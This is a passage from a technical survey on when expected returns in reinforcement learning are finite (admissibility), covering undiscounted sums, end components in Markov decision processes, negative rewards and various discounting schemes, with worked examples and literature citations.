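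For non-negative returns, admissibility doesn't depend on whether the agent may randomise. A random policy could make all its random choices in advance, one for each finite history, and then follow the resulting deterministic policy. Its expected return is therefore an average of the expected returns of deterministic policies, so it can't exceed their supremum. Defining admissibility by a supremum thus gives the same answer for both classes of policies, whereas requiring only that each policy have a finite expected return might not.

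This also explains why authors could start from assumptions that look different. In a chapter of *Proceedings of the Advanced Seminar on Markov Decision Theory*, edited by Tijms and Wessels (1977), van Hee, Hordijk and van der Wal assume a single bound on the expected sum of positive rewards across all deterministic strategies that depend only on the current state and the time. Van der Wal's monograph assumes a finite expectation for each strategy separately, but includes randomized strategies and those that use the whole history. The two assumptions are equivalent because the supremum is the same over both classes of strategies.

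### Later steps and later histories

The definition imposes a separate condition at each step, but for the undiscounted sum of non-negative rewards it is enough to check the first. $G_n$ is $G_1$ without the rewards $R_2, \dots, R_n$, so it is never larger than $G_1$, and any upper bound on the expected return at step 1 also holds at every later step. Conversely, each reward is at most 1, so $G_1$ exceeds $G_n$ by at most $n - 1$, and a bound of $B$ on the expected return at step $n$ gives a bound of $B + n - 1$ at step 1.

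For other return processes, the return at one step need not be related to the return at the next. For example, a process could count only the next reward at odd steps and add up all future rewards at even steps. In an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step, its expected return is 1 at the first step and infinite at the second.

A bound on the expected return also limits the value of any history that the agent can reach. Majeed doesn't give this result alongside the definition, but it follows directly. Suppose returns are non-negative and no policy has an expected return above $B$ at step $n$. Let $h$ be a history of length $n$ that some policy reaches with probability $p > 0$, and let $\sigma$ be any other policy. An agent can follow the first policy, switch to $\sigma$ if it reaches $h$, and otherwise carry on as before. With probability $p$ it reaches $h$, and its expected return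 from there is $V^\sigma_\mu(h)$. All other runs contribute at least 0. The expected return of the combined policy is therefore at least $p\,V^\sigma_\mu(h)$, and it is at most $B$. This holds for every $\sigma$, so

$$V^*_\mu(h) \le \frac{B}{p}.$$

If $B = 5$ and $p = 0.01$, the optimal value at $h$ is at most 500, and it can be exactly 500. Suppose that with probability 0.01 the first percept signals a jackpot, which pays a reward of 1 at each of the next 500 steps, and that there are no other rewards. The expected return at step 1 is then 0.01 · 500 = 5, and the value after the signal is 500.

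The limit is lowest if $p$ is the highest probability with which any policy can reach $h$. Alexander and colleagues split the probability of a history into a factor from the policy and a factor from the environment. The policy's factor is 1 if the policy always takes the next action in $h$, so the highest $p$ is the environment's factor. If $h$ contains ten actions and another policy takes each with probability 1/2, using that policy's $p$ would make the limit 1,024 times higher than necessary. If the environment's factor is 0, no policy can reach $h$, and admissibility puts no limit on the value of $h$.

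With finitely many percepts and actions, there are only finitely many histories of length $n$. The expected return at step $n$ is an average of the values of these histories, so it can't exceed the largest optimal value among the length-$n$ histories that the environment can produce. A non-negative return is therefore admissible exactly when the optimal value is finite at every history that the environment can produce. This equivalence relies on the percept and action sets being finite. If the first percept were a positive whole number $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, and the agent then received a prize of $2^k$, the value would be finite after every first percept, but the expected return at step 1 would be infinite.

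The optimal values of an admissible return may still grow without limit along a single run. Suppose the environment flips a fair coin at each step until it first lands tails, and if that takes $k$ flips, it then pays out a total of $2^k/k^2$ in rewards of at most 1. The expected return at step 1 is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k} \cdot \frac{2^k}{k^2} = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64,$$

so the undiscounted sum is admissible. But the value rises to about 97 after ten heads in a row and to about 51,000 after twenty. Runs of heads become unlikely fast enough to keep the average at the start small.

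### Negative returns

Majeed's definition of a return process allows negative values, even though his rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a sum or average of them is therefore never negative. Admissibility bounds the expected return only from above.

Suppose that cashing in at step $k$ gives the agent a reward of $-1$ instead of $+1$ at each of the next $2^k$ steps. The agent does best by never cashing in, which gives a return of 0. The supremum is therefore 0 and the return is admissible, but an agent that flips a fair coin at each step to decide whether to cash in has an expected return of $-\infty$.

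The agent can avoid the loss in that environment by waiting, but not if the environment flips the coin instead. Every policy then has an expected return of $-\infty$, although the return is finite on every infinite history. The return is still admissible because the supremum, $-\infty$, is less than $\infty$. Admissibility therefore excludes ties at $\infty$ but not ties at $-\infty$, even when one action is clearly better. For example, if one of the two possible first actions earned the agent an extra reward of 1, all policies would still tie at $-\infty$.

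Van Nunen and Wessels note the same limitation for sums of rewards in another chapter of the volume that Tijms and Wessels edited. They assume a common bound on the expected sum of the positive rewards, which keeps the supremum of the values finite, but the value of a particular strategy may still be $-\infty$.

The limit $B/p$ also fails when returns can be negative, because losses on other runs can offset the gains after $h$. If a fair coin at the start decides whether the return is 1,000 or $-1{,}000$, the expected return is 0 under every policy. With $B = 0$ and $p = 1/2$, the formula would limit the value after either result to 0, but the value is 1,000 after the result that gives the positive return.

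Mixtures still give a weaker conclusion when returns can be negative. If every policy has a well-defined expected return below $\infty$, then the expected returns have a common upper bound. If there were no such bound, mixing the candidates as before would yield a policy for which the positive part of the return, $\max(G_n, 0)$, has an infinite expectation. Its expected return would then be $\infty$, or undefined if the negative part also had an infinite expectation. A lower bound needs a separate assumption. Hordijk gets both bounds by requiring the sum of the absolute values of the rewards to have a finite expectation.

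## Environments in which the undiscounted sum is finite

Checking admissibility directly from the definition means working out the expected return of every policy. It is usually easier to find a feature of the environment that bounds the expected return of all policies at once. For the undiscounted sum, the obvious candidate is that the rewards run out. We assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 until we introduce negative rewards below.

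### Runs that end

Majeed gives the example of an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and in which every reward is 0. If the agent reaches this state almost surely under every policy, its total reward is almost surely finite. When the environment depends on the history, reaching the state almost surely does not guarantee admissibility. An example is the agent that is alive at step $n$ with probability $1/n$. Majeed also mentions environments in which the rewards are summable on every infinite history. The cash-in environment is one of these, but its undiscounted sum is not admissible.

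The end also has to come soon enough. Suppose there are a number $N$ and a probability $p > 0$ such that, after every history and whatever the agent does, the run ends within the next $N$ steps with probability at least $p$. Divide the run into blocks of $N$ steps. The run survives the first block with probability at most $1-p$, the first two with probability at most $(1-p)^2$, and so on. The agent can collect at most $N$ in each block it enters, so under every policy

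$$\mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[\text{total reward}] \le N + N(1-p) + N(1-p)^2 + \cdots = \frac{N}{p}.$$

With $N = 10$ and $p = 0.2$, no policy has an expected total above 50. An environment reaches this limit if it gives a reward of 1 at every step and ends the run with probability 0.2 after every tenth step. The run then lasts five blocks of ten steps on average, so the expected total is 50.

The falling risk of death violates the condition. An agent alive at step $n$ dies within the next 10 steps with probability $10/(n+10)$, which is 10/11 at step 1 but 1/100 at step 990. This probability tends to zero, so no $p$ works for all histories, and a larger $N$ doesn't help.

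The condition is stronger than admissibility because it limits the optimal value to $N/p$ after every history, whereas the values of an admissible return can grow without limit along a run. It also excludes some environments where the expected total is finite. For example, if the agent is alive at step $n$ with probability $1/n^2$, the expected total is finite, but the risk of death again falls to zero. A looser condition covers this case. It requires a summable sequence $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ such that, under every policy, the run lasts until step $n$ with probability at most $s_n$. The expected total is then at most $s_1 + s_2 + \cdots$.

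Majeed's condition is sufficient if the environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. Suppose there are $m$ states besides the absorbing one, and every policy reaches the absorbing state almost surely from each of them. Mark the absorbing state. Then, in rounds, mark every state in which each action has a positive chance of leading to a marked state. If some states stayed unmarked, each would have an action leading only to unmarked states, and a policy that always took such actions would never reach the absorbing state from them. So every state is marked within $m$ rounds.

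Let $q$ be the smallest positive transition probability. Whatever the agent does, each step has probability at least $q$ of taking it to a state with an earlier mark. The run therefore ends within $m$ steps with probability at least $q^m$, so the bound above applies with $N = m$ and $p = q^m$.

This bound can be large. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each flip of a fair coin until the coin has landed heads ten times in a row. The state is the length of the current streak, so $m = 10$ and $q = 1/2$, and the bound is $10 \cdot 1{,}024 = 10{,}240$. The expected total is 2,046, far more than the total of 10 from the shortest possible run.

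### End components

In a finite Markov decision process, the undiscounted sum can be admissible even if the agent can keep the run going for ever, provided it cannot keep collecting reward for ever.

*Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) defines an end component as a non-empty set of state-action pairs in which no action has any chance of leading to a state outside the set. The agent must also be able to get from each state in the set to every other using only the set's actions. An agent that keeps to these actions stays inside forever and can revisit any of the states any number of times.

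Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024) state in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* that, for non-negative rewards, the largest expected total is finite exactly when every end component the agent can reach contains only rewards of 0. A computer can check this condition in polynomial time.

For example, an agent with a job receives a reward of 1 each time it works, and then keeps the job with probability 0.9. Otherwise the job ends, and all later rewards are 0. The table shows what happens if the agent can also rest.

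| Actions in the job | End component in the job | Largest expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Work | None | 10 |
| Work, or rest for 0 and keep the job | Resting, which pays 0 | 10 |
| Work, or rest for 0.01 and keep the job | Resting, which pays 0.01 | ∞ |
| Work, or rest for 0.01 and lose the job with probability 0.0001 | None | 100 |

Working is never part of an end component, because the agent can lose the job by working. Resting without pay forms an end component but adds nothing to the total, so the sum is admissible even though the job need not end and Majeed's condition fails. If resting pays 0.01 per step, the total for an agent that rests forever grows without bound. Adding a tiny risk of losing the job while resting removes the end component and makes the largest expected total finite again. Whether the total is finite depends only on which transitions are possible and which rewards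 are positive, though its size also depends on the exact probabilities and rewards.

One direction of the test is easy to prove. If the agent can reach an end component with a positive reward, it can return to the rewarded action again and again, so it has a positive probability of collecting an infinite total. It can do this without randomising. So in a finite Markov decision process with non-negative rewards, the expected returns can't all be finite but unbounded across policies, as they are in the cash-in environment with deterministic policies.

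The pattern of the cash-in environment recurs if only runs that reach a goal count. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) constructs a policy that stays in a rewarding end component until its total reward passes a number $R$, and then tries to reach the goal. Since $R$ can be arbitrarily large, the expected rewards of such policies have no upper bound. In the job example, the agent could keep resting for a reward of 0.01 until it had collected $R$, and then work until the job ended.

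For the other direction, suppose all rewards in every reachable end component are 0. Baier and colleagues simplify the process by merging the states of each end component into a single state and adding an action that leads from there to a final state with reward 0. In the job example, this replaces resting for ever with quitting. The agent can still achieve the same distributions of the total reward, because time spent in an end component adds nothing to the total. The simplified process has no end components except the final state, so every policy reaches the final state almost surely. The marking argument then gives a finite bound for all policies.

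The test works for every environment that can be described with finitely many states, even when policies use the full history. It does not work for infinitely many states. For example, if whole histories serve as states, no state recurs, so there are no end components, and even an environment with reward 1 at every step would pass the test.

### Rewards of both signs

With negative rewards, a sum can fail to exist, for example when the rewards alternate between $1$ and $-1$ forever. We can avoid this by summing gains and losses separately. The gain at step $n$ is $R_n^+ = \max(R_n, 0)$ and the loss is $R_n^- = \max(-R_n, 0)$, so $R_n = R_n^+ - R_n^-$. Both expected sums always exist, and their difference is undefined only if both are infinite.

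The early literature treated positive models, in which no reward is negative, separately from negative models, in which no reward is positive. In the survey chapter *Total Reward Criteria*, Feinberg credits Blackwell, Ornstein and Strauch with the first comprehensive results on positive models, and Strauch with those on negative models. According to Peerzada's (2024) critique of Blackwell's article *Positive Dynamic Programming*, the article's main theorem assumes that the optimal return is bounded. In a positive model, this assumption makes the sum admissible from every starting state.

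In a negative model the sum is always admissible, but every policy may have an expected return of $-\infty$. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, list the usual assumption that some policy has a finite expected return from every state. They also describe the stochastic shortest path model, which has a single absorbing final state and requires only that some policy reach it almost surely from every start. Majeed requires every policy to do so. The difference matters because the effect of a policy that never finishes depends on the sign of the rewards. If the reward is $-1$ for each step before the end, such a policy has a return of $-\infty$ and the agent can avoid it, but if the reward is $1$, the return is $\infty$ and the sum is inadmissible.

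Feinberg notes that the results for the two models differ so much that for a long time it was unclear how to state unified ones. His survey uses what he calls the General Convergence Condition, which requires the expected sum of the gains to be finite from every initial state and under every policy. It places no restriction on the losses. Every policy then has an expected return, either finite or $-\infty$. Van der Wal's lottery argument shows that the expected sums of gains have a common upper bound, so the undiscounted sum is admissible.

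The condition covers positive models with finite expected totals, all negative models, and discounted models. Feinberg turns a discounted model into an undiscounted one by adding an absorbing state with reward 0, sometimes called a grave. A discount factor of 0.9 then becomes a 0.9 probability of avoiding the grave at each step.

Most of Feinberg's survey allows countably many states, so its results also apply to general reinforcement learning with histories as states. But if no reward is negative, the General Convergence Condition is equivalent to admissibility, and it gives no way to check whether a given environment satisfies it. For finite Markov decision processes, the end-component test provides a check. The condition holds exactly when no end component contains a positive reward, regardless of any negative rewards.

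A fair game shows what can go wrong without the condition. At each step the agent can bet on a fair coin, winning or losing 1, or quit for good. Suppose it bets until it is 1 ahead and then quits. It almost surely gets 1 ahead eventually, so its expected return is 1. But under any betting strategy, the expected total after a fixed number of steps is 0. After 100 steps, about 92% of runs have ended with a total of 1, and the other 8% are about 11.6 behind on average.

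The agent could also wait until it is 100 or a million ahead. Each of these policies almost surely reaches its target, so the supremum of the expected returns is $\infty$, although every bet is fair and every reward is between $-1$ and 1. The General Convergence Condition fails here because an agent that keeps betting wins infinitely often. In the expected total at any fixed step, large losses on the way offset these gains.

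*Stochastic Processes with Expected Stopping Time* (2021) bounds the expected total reward in a finite Markov decision process where no policy has a long-run average reward above 0. The bound depends on the smallest positive transition probability and the largest absolute reward, and the proof counts rewards over a fixed number of steps. The betting game meets the condition because its long-run average is 0, and its expected total after any fixed number of steps is bounded. But this doesn't make the return over the whole run admissible, because the agent has unlimited time and can choose when to quit.

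### Counting visits

Lee and Ryu need a finite value because they extend the theory of policy gradient methods to the undiscounted sum. These methods repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that increases the expected return, and most of the theory behind them assumes discounting.

One set of assumptions is that there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded and may have either sign, and policies depend only on the current state. The expected sum of gains and the expected sum of losses must also both be finite, from every state and under every policy. This last condition is stricter than the General Convergence Condition, which allows the expected sum of losses to be infinite. It holds exactly when every reward in every end component is 0.

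Lee and Ryu call a state recurrent under a given policy if an agent that starts there almost surely returns, and transient otherwise. An agent in a recurrent state returns infinitely often, so if it received a non-zero reward there with positive probability, its gains or losses would add up to infinity. Lee and Ryu's assumption rules this out, so the reward in every recurrent state must be 0, and only visits to transient states affect the value.

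The transition probabilities between transient states form a matrix $T$, with zeros in the rows and columns of the recurrent states. The entry of $T^k$ for two transient states is the probability of being in the second one $k$ steps after starting in the first. These probabilities shrink fast enough for their sum to converge, and if $r$ lists the expected reward in each state, the values are

$$V = r + Tr + T^2r + \cdots = (I - T)^{-1}r,$$

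where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the job without rest, there is one transient state, $T$ is the number 0.9 and the formula gives $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$.

In another job, the agent alternates between day shifts, which pay 1, and night shifts, which pay 0.5. After each night shift the job ends with probability 0.2. Then

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I-T)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 5 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

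The entries of the inverse are expected numbers of visits. An agent that starts with a day shift works five day shifts and five night shifts on average, so its value is $5 \cdot 1 + 5 \cdot 0.5 = 7.5$. If it starts with a night shift, it works four day shifts and five night shifts on average, so its value is 6.5. Lee and Ryu call these expected visits the transient visitation measure. The same calculation would fail with the full transition matrix, which includes the state after the job, because the expected number of visits to that state is infinite.

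Whether a state is recurrent depends on the policy. If resting is possible, the job is recurrent under a policy that always rests and transient under one that sometimes works. A slight change in the policy can therefore make the value jump. Lee and Ryu prove that the same states are recurrent under all policies that give every action a positive probability. Policies with a softmax output layer, which are typical of deep reinforcement learning, satisfy this condition.

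Two ways of training language models use no discounting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects human judgements of the model's answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a check, such as whether the answer to a mathematical problem is correct. In both, the model receives a finite reward once, at the end of its answer. If rewards have size at most $R$, the return is between $-R$ and $R$ on every run. An answer that never ends has return 0, so the return is bounded even if nothing forces the model to stop.

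The matrix formula requires more than that. Lee and Ryu assume finitely many states, but if the state is the text so far, answers of unlimited length require infinitely many. Setting a maximum length solves this. Their assumption also depends on the model receiving only a single reward, at the end. If the model instead also received a reward of $-0.01$ for every word and could go on writing forever, the expected total of its negative rewards could be infinite. The return would still be admissible, because the expected total of its positive rewards would be at most $R$.

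### A cap on the total reward

One can also impose finiteness by definition. Legg and Hutter want to measure an agent's intelligence by its performance across a wide range of environments. They point out that geometric discounting makes the sum finite and determines how much early rewards count compared with late ones. But it also requires choosing a discount factor, and they want a single measure without such a parameter. They therefore admit only reward-summable environments, whose total reward can't exceed 1. Any preference for early rewards then has to be part of the environment.

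The return in every reward-summable environment is bounded by 1, and boundedness is the strongest of the four degrees of finiteness. Because the bound is the same for all these environments, an average over them is also finite.

The restriction is severe because Legg and Hutter also allow only finitely many different rewards. If the smallest positive one is 0.01, the agent can receive at most 100 positive rewards in its infinite run. Rewards cannot shrink forever, as in $1/2, 1/4, 1/8, \dots$.

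An environment can still weight early actions more heavily by ending the run at random, so that the ending probability takes the role of the discount factor. Consider the example in which each reward equals the agent's latest action, 0 or 1. Cutting off the rewards once the total reaches 1 would make the sum finite, but the steady policy, the coin flipper and the late starter would all end up with a total of 1 almost surely. Suppose instead that the run ends with a fixed probability after each action, and the environment gives a single reward, equal to the last action. The total is then at most 1, and its expected value is 1 for the steady policy and 0.5 for the coin flipper. For the late starter, which picks 0 for its first 100 actions, the expected total is about 0.00003 if the ending probability is 0.1, and about 0.90 if it is 0.001.

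Legg and Hutter consider the objection that a cap on total reward is natural for a game such as chess but not for an environment meant to be the agent's whole universe. They answer that a universe contains no rewards. Strictly speaking, a separate goal system should interpret the state of the universe and reward the agent, and the cap would be a rule for that system. This is a fair answer for someone who designs the rewards, but it doesn't help someone who is given an environment and must find out whether it obeys the cap.

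Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, ran into this problem when they turned the definition into a working test. They generated environments as random programs and had no way of knowing whether a program would satisfy the bound. Running a program can reveal a violation but can't rule one out, and no algorithm can decide the question for all programs. For example, a program could carry out one step of a long computation in each cycle, giving a reward of 0 until the computation finishes and 1 in every cycle after that. This program satisfies the bound exactly if the computation never finishes, and Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a computation finishes.

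Legg and Veness considered geometric discounting but rejected it for long trials because it gives the least weight to the late cycles, when the agent has probably learnt the most. They instead used undiscounted, bounded rewards over trials of a fixed length. The sum of rewards then has finitely many terms, so it is finite for any program that completes its cycles.

Alexander and colleagues bound the expected total reward instead of the actual total. They call an environment well-behaved if it is computable, its probabilities are rational numbers, and every agent's value exists and lies between $-1$ and 1. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at each step while it is alive, and is alive at step $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$. Its expected total is 1, so the environment is well-behaved. But the actual total can be any whole number, so the environment is not reward-summable, and dividing all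 rewards by a constant would not make it reward-summable.

For non-negative rewards, requiring values of at most 1 is only slightly stronger than requiring admissibility. If the expected totals in an environment have a common bound $B$, dividing every reward by a rational number at least as large as $B$ makes the totals at most 1. No algorithm can recognise well-behaved environments either, because the program with the long computation has value 0 if the computation never finishes and infinite value otherwise.

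When rewards can be negative, a well-behaved environment may not have an admissible return, because Alexander and colleagues define value as the limit, as $t$ grows, of the expected total after $t$ steps. In the betting game this limit is 0 for every agent, so the game is well-behaved. Yet an agent that quits once it is 100 ahead almost surely leaves with 100, so its expected final total is 100 rather than 0.

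In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen (2021) define a reinforcement learning framework as a set of agents, a set of environments and a function that assigns a real number, the total expected reward, to every pair of an agent and an environment. Because $\infty$ is not a real number, the definition excludes any environment in which even one of the agents has an infinite expected total. They say the definition makes explicit a decision that much of the literature leaves implicit.

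## Discounted returns and summable weights

The conditions so far keep the return finite by restricting the environment. Discounting instead changes the return itself, by multiplying each future reward by a weight. If the weights shrink fast enough, the sum stays finite even when rewards continue forever.

### Fixed weights

Suppose an agent at step $n$ gives the reward $m$ steps ahead a fixed weight $w_m \ge 0$. Its return is

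$$G_n = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} w_m R_{n+m}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, this return process is admissible in every environment exactly when the weights are summable, meaning that $W = w_1 + w_2 + \cdots$ is finite. Since no reward exceeds 1, $G_n \le W$ on every infinite history, so no policy has an expected return above $W$. Conversely, if every reward is 1, then $G_n = W$ under every policy, so the return is inadmissible in that environment when $W$ is infinite.

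Summable weights therefore give a bounded return, the strongest of the four degrees of finiteness, and the bound is the same in all environments. A return without summable weights, such as the undiscounted sum, can still be admissible in some environments.

Geometric weights $w_m = \gamma^{m-1}$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ no return exceeds 10. In the cash-in environment, where the undiscounted total doubles with each step of waiting, the agent then does best to cash in at step 5, for a discounted return of about 6.3. Discounting also makes the return converge when rewards alternate between $-1$ and $1$ forever. The return is $-1 + 0.9 - 0.81 + \cdots = -1/1.9$, or about $-0.53$.

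Hutter divides the return by the sum of the weights, which keeps it between 0 and 1 and doesn't change how policies rank. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* measures how far ahead an agent looks by its effective horizon, the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total weight. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this horizon is 44 steps.

Every $\gamma$ below 1 makes the return finite, but the choice of $\gamma$ can greatly affect what the agent does and how much reward it collects. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated an agent that could either take a reward of 4 at any step or follow a route that gave 1,000 at every sixth step and nothing in between. With $\gamma$ at 0.4 or below, the agent always took the 4 and collected 792 in 200 steps.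 At 0.6 or above, it collected 33,000.

### Power-law weights

The weights $1/m^2$ limit every return to their sum of about 1.64. More generally, the weights $m^{-\beta}$ are summable exactly when $\beta > 1$, and their sum is then at most $\beta/(\beta-1)$. If $\beta$ is just above 1, almost all of the weight lies in the very distant future. For $\beta = 1.01$, the sum is about 100.6, but the first million weights contribute only about 13.5.

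These weights depend on the delay until the reward arrives. Hutter attaches weights to the step number instead, so the reward at step $k$ has the same weight $\gamma_k$ no matter when the agent considers it. He requires only that the weights be summable and never increase. The table gives four examples from his paper and shows how many steps carry half of the remaining weight when the agent is at step 10 and at step 1,000.

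| Weight of the reward at step $k$ | Sum of the weights from step $k$ on | Steps with half of it, at step 10 | Steps with half of it, at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.95^k$ | $20 \cdot 0.95^k$ | 14 | 14 |
| $1/(k(k+1))$ | $1/k$ | 10 | 1,000 |
| $k^{-1.5}$ | about $2/\sqrt{k}$ | about 30 | about 3,000 |
| $1/(k \ln^2 k)$, from $k = 2$ | about $1/\ln k$ | about 80 | about 1 million |

The agent looks equally far ahead at every age with geometric weights, but further ahead as it ages with the others. Hutter likes weights whose horizon grows in proportion to age because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance. He adds that people aged $k$ years usually don't plan more than about $k$ years ahead.

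An agent with a bounded return can still change its plans merely because time has passed. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, call an agent's weights time-consistent if this never happens. They prove that weights are time-consistent exactly when those the agent uses at a later step are proportional to those it originally gave the same rewards. Weights fixed for each step number always meet this condition, while weights that depend only on the delay before a reward meet it only if they are geometric.

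Suppose an agent gives weight 1 to the next two rewards and 0 to all others. Its return is at most 2, so it is admissible everywhere. Lattimore and Hutter place it in a version of the environment where the only reward is $1 - 1/t$, given for leaving. This reward is 1/2 at first, then 2/3, 3/4 and so on. At every step, the agent plans to wait one more step and then leave, so it never leaves and gets no reward. An agent with geometric weights and $\gamma = 0.9$ waits twice and leaves with a reward of 3/4, because $0.9^2 \cdot 3/4 \approx 0.61$ is the highest discounted reward available.

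### Discounting as a chance of ending

Lattimore and Hutter mention that one can justify geometric discounting by assuming that the agent dies with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. Feinberg's absorbing grave expresses the same idea. To see why the two are equivalent, suppose that after each reward the run ends with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever has happened so far, and that all later rewards are 0. The agent is still in the run for the $m$-th future reward with probability $\gamma^{m-1}$. Since the ending is independent of everything else, the expected undiscounted sum is

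$$\sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{m-1}\, \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[R_{n+m}] = \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\left[\sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{m-1} R_{n+m}\right].$$

The right-hand side is the expected discounted return in the original environment, where the run never ends. The two sides are equal for every policy, so they rank policies the same way. The returns themselves can still have different distributions. If every reward is 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted return is always 10, while the number of rewards before a random ending averages 10 but can be any positive whole number.

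The same construction works for any weights that start at 1 and never increase. If the run continues after the $m$-th reward with probability $w_{m+1}/w_m$, the agent receives the $m$-th reward with probability $w_m$, and the expected number of rewards is the sum of the weights. So the weights are summable exactly when the expected lifetime is finite. The weights $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots$ give the same chances of continuing as for the agent with a falling risk of death, whose expected lifetime is infinite.

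### Hyperbolic weights

The weights $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots$ are a case of hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that arrives $m$ steps after the next one has weight $1/(1+\kappa m)$ for some $\kappa > 0$. Economists and psychologists use it to describe human choices. Lattimore and Hutter cite evidence that many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but switch to the \$100 once the 30 days have passed. Hyperbolic weights with $\kappa = 1$ per day reproduce this switch. Thirty days ahead, the \$100 is worth 3.23 and the \$110 is worth 3.44, but on the day the \$100 is available, it is worth 100 and the \$110 is worth 55.

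The hyperbolic weights $1/(1+\kappa m)$ are never summable, because for $m \ge 1$ each is at least $1/(1+\kappa)$ times $1/m$, and the sum of $1/m$ diverges. One remedy is to raise them to a power $\beta > 1$, which gives the summable weights $1/(1+\kappa m)^\beta$.

Lattimore and Hutter mention this remedy but assume only that, under every policy, the expected discounted reward after step $t$ tends to 0 as $t$ grows. Summable weights satisfy this in every environment. Other weights, including the constant weight 1, satisfy it only if the expected rewards fall off. For example, if the rewards and the weights are both $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots$, the return is $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \cdots \approx 1.64$, although neither sequence has a finite sum.

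This assumption does not guarantee admissibility, because it applies to each policy separately and Lattimore and Hutter consider only deterministic policies. The cash-in environment satisfies it even when all weights equal 1, because the total is finite under each deterministic policy, but the expected returns have no common bound. That environment also has no best policy, so their theorem that one always exists needs a stronger assumption. Admissibility holds if, after some step $t$, no policy has an expected remaining return above a fixed bound, such as 1. Every policy's expected return is then at most that bound plus the sum of the weights up to step $t$.

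Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, derive the exponent from a belief about when the run will end. They work in continuous time and suppose that the run ends at a constant rate $\lambda$, which the agent doesn't know. If its belief about $\lambda$ is a gamma distribution with shape $\alpha_0$ and rate $\beta_0$, the run lasts until time $t$ with probability

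$$S(t) = \frac{1}{(1 + t/\beta_0)^{\alpha_0}}.$$

Ordinary hyperbolic discounting is the case $\alpha_0 = 1$. The area under $S$ is the expected lifetime, which is $\beta_0/(\alpha_0 - 1)$ if $\alpha_0 > 1$ and infinite otherwise. If the rate $\lambda$ is known and positive, the expected lifetime is $1/\lambda$, which is finite. But if $\alpha_0 \le 1$, the agent considers rates near 0 so likely that the average of $1/\lambda$ is infinite.

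Schultheis and colleagues state that the value is well defined if $\alpha_0 > 1$ and the rewards are bounded above, and that it is infinite if $\alpha_0 \le 1$ and the rewards are bounded below. The second statement is too strong, because rewards that are all 0 are bounded below but give a value of 0 for every $\alpha_0$. The proof works if the rewards stay above some positive number.

Even for $\alpha_0 > 1$, the bound on the value rises with the age of the run, because a run that has lasted a long time probably has a low rate of ending. The expected remaining lifetime at time $t$ is $(\beta_0 + t)/(\alpha_0 - 1)$. In one of their experiments, with $\alpha_0 = 3$ and $\beta_0 = 1$, this is 0.5 at the start and 50.5 at time 100.

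Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, allow any positive weights that start at 1 and never increase, provided the run has a known finite length. The return then has finitely many terms, so it is finite even with ordinary hyperbolic weights. Lamont and colleagues could likewise run experiments with $\beta = 1$ because their agent planned at most ten steps ahead.

For infinite runs, Moghimi and colleagues assume that the weights are summable and also cap the ratio of each weight to the previous one at some number below 1. If the cap is 10/11 and the original weights are $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots$, the first eleven weights stay the same and each later weight is 10/11 of the one before. The sum is about 3.93, so the cap alone makes these weights summable.

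A finite return doesn't require such a cap. For example, the weights $1/m^2$ are summable, although the ratio of each weight to the one before it tends to 1. But the usual proof that repeated updates bring an estimated value closer to the true one needs the cap, which keeps this ratio below some number less than 1. Kim and Lee make a similar distinction when they define discount sequences as non-negative and summable but extend their results only to those that decay faster than a geometric sequence.

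Moghimi and colleagues also approximate hyperbolic weights by a weighted average of several geometric ones. The average of $\gamma^m$ over all $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 is exactly $1/(1+m)$, and these weights have an infinite sum. Averaging over finitely many values of $\gamma$ below 1 always gives weights with a finite sum, but that sum depends on how many values are used. With equally weighted, evenly spaced values, the sum is about 4.3 for ten values from 0.05 to 0.95 and about 6.6 for a hundred values from 0.005 to 0.995. It grows without limit as the spacing shrinks.

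They tested this approximation on 50 Atari games. One agent kept to the weights it had at the start of the game, while another restarted them at every step, which makes its plans inconsistent. The consistent agent did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of about 18% across all 50.

### Weights that depend on the history

Majeed allows the weights to be random. The weight $\gamma_{n,m}$ that an agent at step $n$ gives to the reward $m$ steps ahead can depend on everything that happens up to step $n+m$. His condition, numbered (2.34) in the thesis, is

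$$0 < \sup_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[\Gamma_n] < \infty, \qquad \text{where } \Gamma_n = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \gamma_{n,m}.$$

The lower bound excludes only weights that almost surely add up to 0 under every policy. The upper bound makes the return admissible if the weights are non-negative. Since no reward exceeds 1, $G_n \le \Gamma_n$ on every infinite history, so $\sup_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[G_n] \le \sup_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[\Gamma_n] < \infty$.

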